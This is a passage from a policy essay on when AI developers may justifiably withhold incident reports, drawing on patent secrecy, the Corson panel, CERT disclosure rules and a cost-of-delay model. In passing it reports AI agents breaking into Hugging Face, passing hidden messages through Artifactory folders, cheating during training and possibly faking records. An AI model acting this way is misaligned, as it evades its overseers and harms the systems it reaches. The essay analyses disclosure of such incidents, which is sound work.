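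Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies with a high share of secret patents tended to leave the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was concentrated in small companies and those without government research contracts. Gross also searched the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogs for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogs.

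But the orders did keep the technology hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books until 1945, when the orders ended. So Gross's study supports both sides, because secrecy worked but held back other inventors.

The comparison with AI incidents is imperfect because a secrecy order also stopped the inventor from getting a patent and usually from selling the product, which gave companies a reason to change fields that incident researchers don't have. The delay in follow-on work is more relevant, and a delay of three or four years would be very harmful in AI, where models change within months. Gross found no detectable effect on citations of patents held by government research contractors, who could ask for permission to share secret inventions with trusted companies. This is weak evidence that giving vetted researchers access avoids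 some of the damage, though contractors, unlike other companies, also had the government as a customer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Secrecy can also have what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful research or speech because they fear the consequences.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

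The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

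Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer. OpenAI would have good reason to act if someone had passed on an unfixed security flaw, but the dismissals look much worse if the information was merely embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell which it was, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the researchers shared.

Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's employees now talk less to evaluators. Such a change would be hard to detect, because an engineer who decides not to mention something leaves no record, whereas the flu researchers who halted their experiments in 2012 announced it. The risk that employees will say less seems serious because evaluators rely on these conversations. For example, the remark about training agents to collaborate came from a researcher, not a transcript. An employee who knows that a colleague lost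 his job over his contact with METR, but not which rule he broke, has good reason to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing anything confidential by publishing what employees may tell an evaluator.

### What the law protects

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

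California's SB 53 now protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

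That list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so this law probably wouldn't protect Korbak's conversations with METR, whatever he said in them, although other employment laws might. The second condition depends on the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. An employee who reported a series of smaller break-ins to the attorney general might therefore have to argue that the company had broken the act. The simplest improvement would be to add evaluators invited by the company to the list of protected recipients.

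Researchers outside the companies face a different legal risk. Testing whether a model will misbehave often means trying to get around its safeguards, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters more to most researchers, since a company can close an account in minutes. It is hard to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, so someone independent might have to vet applicants. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but that doesn't prevent a company from suing.

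Such promises would help people study models the public can already use. With enough money, an outside team could give GPT-5.6 Sol impossible tasks in a sealed environment and see whether its agents start leaving one another messages. The team could not do the same with the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, or read the logs of an incident a company has never announced.

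## What test should a report pass before it is withheld?

When a company says nothing about an incident, outsiders can't tell whether it had a good reason. A published rule would help because the company would have to show that its reason met it. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the AI industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

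A panel on Cold War science, security specialists who handle software flaws, and a group of AI researchers have all proposed criteria for similar decisions, and a test for withholding reports could build on them.

### The Corson panel

In 1982 a panel chaired by the physicist Dale Corson examined whether open research at American universities was helping the Soviet military. Martin Hellman, Ron Rivest and Bobby Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, were among the people who briefed it. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), recommended no restrictions on any university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

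- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States is the only source of the information, or any friendly country that could also supply it protects it equally well.

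Some research might meet all four without justifying classification. In those cases the panel would have given the funding agency 60 days to read a manuscript and ask for changes, but the agency could not have ordered them. The government would also have had to record and count such restrictions. President Reagan's 1985 directive was simpler. The Congressional Research Service (2004) summarizes it as leaving fundamental research unrestricted and classifying the rare exception.

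The panel had some evidence for favoring openness by default. It examined the country's losses of critical technology, and nobody showed it a documented case that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade had done more damage. Inman had told Congress in 1980 that there were documented cases of losses through open publication, but he may have meant other kinds of publication than scientific work.

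The National Academies panel worried most about know-how, especially the "recipe" of practical steps that turns a scientific principle into a product. It thought that people rarely passed on know-how in writing, and that the main risk therefore came from foreign visitors who worked in a laboratory for a long time. But an agent's transcript does put know-how in writing, because it records the practical steps, including the ones that failed.

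For an incident report, whoever might misuse the information would take the place of the Soviet Union in the criteria. To withhold something, the developer would have to identify a dangerous technique, show that it would soon give that person or country a significant advantage, and show that they couldn't get it elsewhere. Under this test, the developer could not withhold the date of an incident or the fact that nobody was monitoring the agents. Embarrassment and commercial sensitivity are not among the criteria.

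A company could fairly object that the panel wrote its rule for universities, which, unlike companies, had never set up broad controls on access to their research. The criteria also leave out the victims of an incident and the harm done by keeping a particular lesson secret.

### Rules for disclosing software flaws

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) sets out the approach of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Under this approach, whoever is handling a security flaw should decide whether to disclose it at all, how much to release, to whom, and through what channel.

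The usual answer to the first question is yes. CERT/CC accepts that some flaws could endanger lives and may have to stay secret indefinitely, until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems. But a decision to keep a flaw secret holds only while there is no evidence that attackers know about it or are using it.

A notice should give its recipients enough detail to do what they need to do, because disclosure is meant to prompt action. CERT/CC warns software makers against fixing a flaw silently, because many users won't install an update unless they know what it repairs. Disclosure should normally be public, though private notices may be enough if the maker can reach every affected user.

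These rules would require an incident report to include at least enough detail for another developer to recognize the same fault in its own tests. A report saying only that an agent "behaved unexpectedly" and that the company has "strengthened safeguards" would amount to a silent fix.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, describe a widely held view among security researchers that disclosure should proceed in stages and eventually become public. They concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. It also applies to monitoring AI agents. A developer may reasonably keep the details of a monitor secret, but a monitor is weak if it works only while agents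 misunderstand it.

OpenAI already follows rules of this kind for ordinary software flaws. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software through AI-powered analysis or its own use of the software. The policy would therefore seem to cover a flaw that an agent exploits during a test, but not the agent's decision to exploit it.

### Guidance on risky AI research

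In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed practice in biology, nuclear technology and computer security. They recommend that AI companies put members of their safety and security teams on a review board, have researchers complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, and store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories.

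For an incident report, the time stamp may be the most useful of these. It would show what the company knew and when, which outsiders have had to reconstruct for most of the 2026 cases. The review board would help less, because its members would all work for the company whose mistake they were reviewing.

Like Judge Warren in the *Progressive* case, Wasil and colleagues give weight to the fact that publication can't be undone, particularly when its consequences are very uncertain. That is a good argument for withholding a new training method. It is weaker for withholding an incident report, because a company that publishes later can't undo the harm that happened in the meantime.

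### How long to wait

None of these criteria determines how long a justified delay should last. A simple model can illustrate what that depends on, though its numbers are invented.

Suppose that withholding a report costs *b* per week because other developers repeat the failure. Publishing it lets attackers misuse the details, which would cost *a* per week at first and less as people repair their systems at rate *k*. The total loss from publishing at week *T* is

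Loss(*T*) = *bT* + ∫<sub>*T*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *a*·e<sup>−*kt*</sup> d*t* = *bT* + (*a*/*k*)·e<sup>−*kT*</sup>

The first term is the harm from silence up to week *T*, and the second is all the misuse after that week. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, *T* = ln(*a*/*b*)/*k*, if *a* is greater than *b*. Otherwise the company should publish at once.

Let *a* = 6 and *b* = 2, and suppose people repair half the remaining systems every two weeks, so that *k* is about 0.35. Another week of silence is worthwhile if it prevents more than 2 units of misuse. The weekly misuse that publication would allow falls from 6 to 3 after two weeks and to 1.5 after four. It reaches 2 after about 3.2 weeks, which is the best time to publish. The total loss is then 12.1, compared with 17.3 for publishing immediately and about 17 for waiting eight weeks.

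| Change to the example | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 weeks |
| Publication doubles the speed of repair | 1.2 weeks |
| Attackers have an even chance of finding the details every two weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| Private warnings to other developers halve *b* | 5.2 weeks |
| The developer doubles its estimate of *a* | 5.2 weeks |
| Nobody can repair anything, ever | No end |

Because the danger in the last row never shrinks, secrecy is justified indefinitely if *a* exceeds *b* and not at all if *b* exceeds *a*. A method for making a virus more dangerous might justify indefinite secrecy. But *b* may grow as more companies run capable agents, because more of them can repeat a failure, so even a report withheld indefinitely needs an occasional review.

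A weakness that nobody can repair in secret may still be repairable once the report is public. If people will start repairs only after they read the report, delaying it doesn't reduce later misuse at all, and publishing at once is best. Telling those people privately also works if the developer knows who they are.

The best length of delay also depends on which outsiders would discover the details anyway. CERT/CC points out that adversaries may find and use a flaw whatever the people handling the disclosure decide. If attackers find it and keep quiet, they can misuse it while other developers remain unaware of it, so the best delay is shorter. Once the developer knows that attackers have the details, delay prevents little further misuse, which fits CERT/CC's condition on secrecy.

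If honest outsiders find the details and publish them, as researchers did with the German wiki, the delay ends. In the model, the chance of such a discovery doesn't change the best publication date to aim for, but only makes the company less likely to be the one that chooses the date.

The model is least reliable when the person estimating *a* gains from secrecy. Each doubling of the estimate adds two weeks to the delay, because half the remaining systems are repaired every two weeks. A tenfold exaggeration extends the delay to 9.8 weeks and raises the true loss to 20.2, more than the loss from publishing immediately. Overstating the danger fourfold leads to a delay of 7.2 weeks, while overstating the repair time fourfold leads to 12.7. But outsiders can check the repair time more easily, for example by asking the software's maker whether a fix exists.

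Even an honest company can wait too long, because other developers and their victims bear most of *b*. A company that counts only its own losses may put *b* near zero, and by that estimate it should never publish. The Next Web relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki posts for weeks before outsiders revealed them. The posts were on a public website, so it is hard to see what misuse the silence prevented.

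Someone other than the developer should therefore check the estimates, preferably someone who doesn't also set the fines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. It suggests governments may need a separate system for each.

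The choice is easier if the company can publish the report in parts, rather than all at once as assumed so far. Suppose the explanation of the cause accounts for 1.8 of the weekly harm from silence and 1 of the possible misuse, while the attack code accounts for the other 0.2 of the weekly harm and 5 of the possible misuse. The company should publish the explanation immediately and the code after about nine weeks, which reduces the total loss from 12.1 to 5.3. Real harms won't divide so neatly, but publishing in parts will often do better than choosing the best single date.

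The model still leaves out a good deal, including owners who never repair their systems and rare catastrophes, which don't cause harm at a steady weekly rate. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any incident of 2026, so the formula can't justify a particular number of weeks.

### Four items from a report

The criteria give different answers for different parts of an incident report.

| Item | Corson criteria | Software disclosure | AI research guidance | Delay model |
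|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired software flaw | Publish, unless it gives an adversary a significant advantage | Tell whoever can fix it now, and usually the public later | Review the risk first, and keep a time-stamped copy | Wait while repairs proceed |
| Identity of an affected organization | Publish | Tell the organization, and name it if others need to act | Little guidance | Unclear, because consent has no place in the formula |
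| Raw transcripts | Withhold only dangerous techniques | Give each reader what he needs to act | Store privately, perhaps share with trusted researchers | Set a separate date for each part |
| Evidence about the model's design | Withhold the recipe if it meets all four criteria | Tell developers enough to avoid the same fault | Lean toward withholding | Wait months if rivals catch up slowly |

The Corson criteria work badly for many unrepaired flaws. The flaw in Australia's Medicare statistics portal could have helped a thief, but it probably wouldn't have given a hostile country a significant military advantage. Under the criteria, taken literally, OpenAI could have published the flaw before the government could fix it. The panel was concerned with the Soviet military and had no reason to consider ordinary crime. CERT/CC's approach works much better here. The portal had one operator, so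 OpenAI needed to tell that operator immediately, and the public could have learned about the break-in without ever learning how to repeat it.

Some weaknesses don't have a patch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages by creating folders in a storage area of Artifactory, JFrog's software for distributing code packages. They needed only the permissions required to install packages. METR published this and added that, as it understood the product, Artifactory isn't designed to stop users from communicating. Any company that relies on it to keep agents apart has to change its own setup, and most would learn that only from a public report. The delay model supports publishing this weakness at once, as does CERT/CC's aim of provoking action.

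The Corson criteria cover only technologies, so they give no reason to withhold the name of an affected organization. This is another gap, because naming a victim can invite more attacks. METR's report named Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and made clear that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. It did not name the Modal customer whose rented sandbox the agents used to reach the internet. Leaving out the customer's name seems right, since other developers can learn from the incident without it. But if the break-in had exposed the data of the customer's users, those users would have needed to know.

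Raw transcripts are difficult because their contents become harmless at very different speeds. A password is useless as soon as someone replaces it, a rival may be able to learn from a model's reasoning for months, and a stranger's medical details stay private for life. If a company sets a single release date for the whole transcript, one sensitive page can keep the rest secret forever. The software rules also support different levels of disclosure for different readers. Another developer can fix its tests after reading a summary, but a researcher who doubts the company's account of the agents' motives needs the complete record. Giving developers a summary and vetted researchers the full text meets both needs. A time-stamped copy would add some protection against later editing by the company, but not against records the agents faked during the run.

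The sharpest disagreement is about the model's design. OpenAI disclosed that its prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but withheld some of the training context and the figures on transcript length.

A full training method is close to what the Corson panel meant by a recipe, and Wasil and colleagues would worry about handing one to careless developers. CERT/CC's questions support disclosing some of it, because if a training method made agents more likely to cheat, developers using similar methods would have to act, and they can't do so without some description of it. OpenAI's finding that cheating became more common during training is useful to them without being a recipe. Withholding the transcript figures is harder to justify under the Corson criteria. OpenAI cited intellectual property, but the criteria would have required it to explain what significant advantage an adversary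 could gain from the figures.

The delay model can justify a long wait for design details, though not an endless one. If the harm from sharing them halves every six months as rivals catch up, and *a* and *b* are still 6 and 2, the best delay is about 41 weeks. But *a* should include only harm to the public, not the company's lost sales, and the company is poorly placed to separate the two.

### A rule for withholding

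These disagreements are manageable if each set of criteria is used for the decisions it suits. The Corson panel was right to make secrecy the exception and to require a specific reason for it. But its idea of harm is too narrow for AI incidents, so the rule should also count crimes against ordinary people and violations of their privacy. CERT/CC's questions are better for deciding who should get an item and in how much detail.

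For each item it wants to withhold, a developer would have to write down what harm publication would do, who outside the company would suffer it, and what would end the danger. It would immediately tell anyone who had to fix something. It would also set a date for publishing the item, and could postpone that date only if an outside reader with the full text agreed. Personal data and methods of mass killing would need an exemption from the fixed date, but an outside reader would still have to review them.

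Google would have failed the first step when it kept quiet about the Gemini break-ins. Its reason was that the break-ins had done no harm, which doesn't identify any harm from publishing them. OpenAI could have met the requirement for withholding the flaws in JFrog's software until JFrog had fixed them and users had had time to install the update. Anthropic could name a harm from publishing the passages it redacted in METR's assessment, since the evidence might help careless developers, but an outside reader would have had to confirm that for each passage.

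The rule would probably fail if developers could use the exemptions freely. The Corson panel's requirement to record and count restrictions would help. A developer could publish how many items it was withholding, on what grounds and for how long, without revealing their contents. If one company claimed a catastrophic risk for two passages a year and another for two hundred, outsiders would at least know to question the second.
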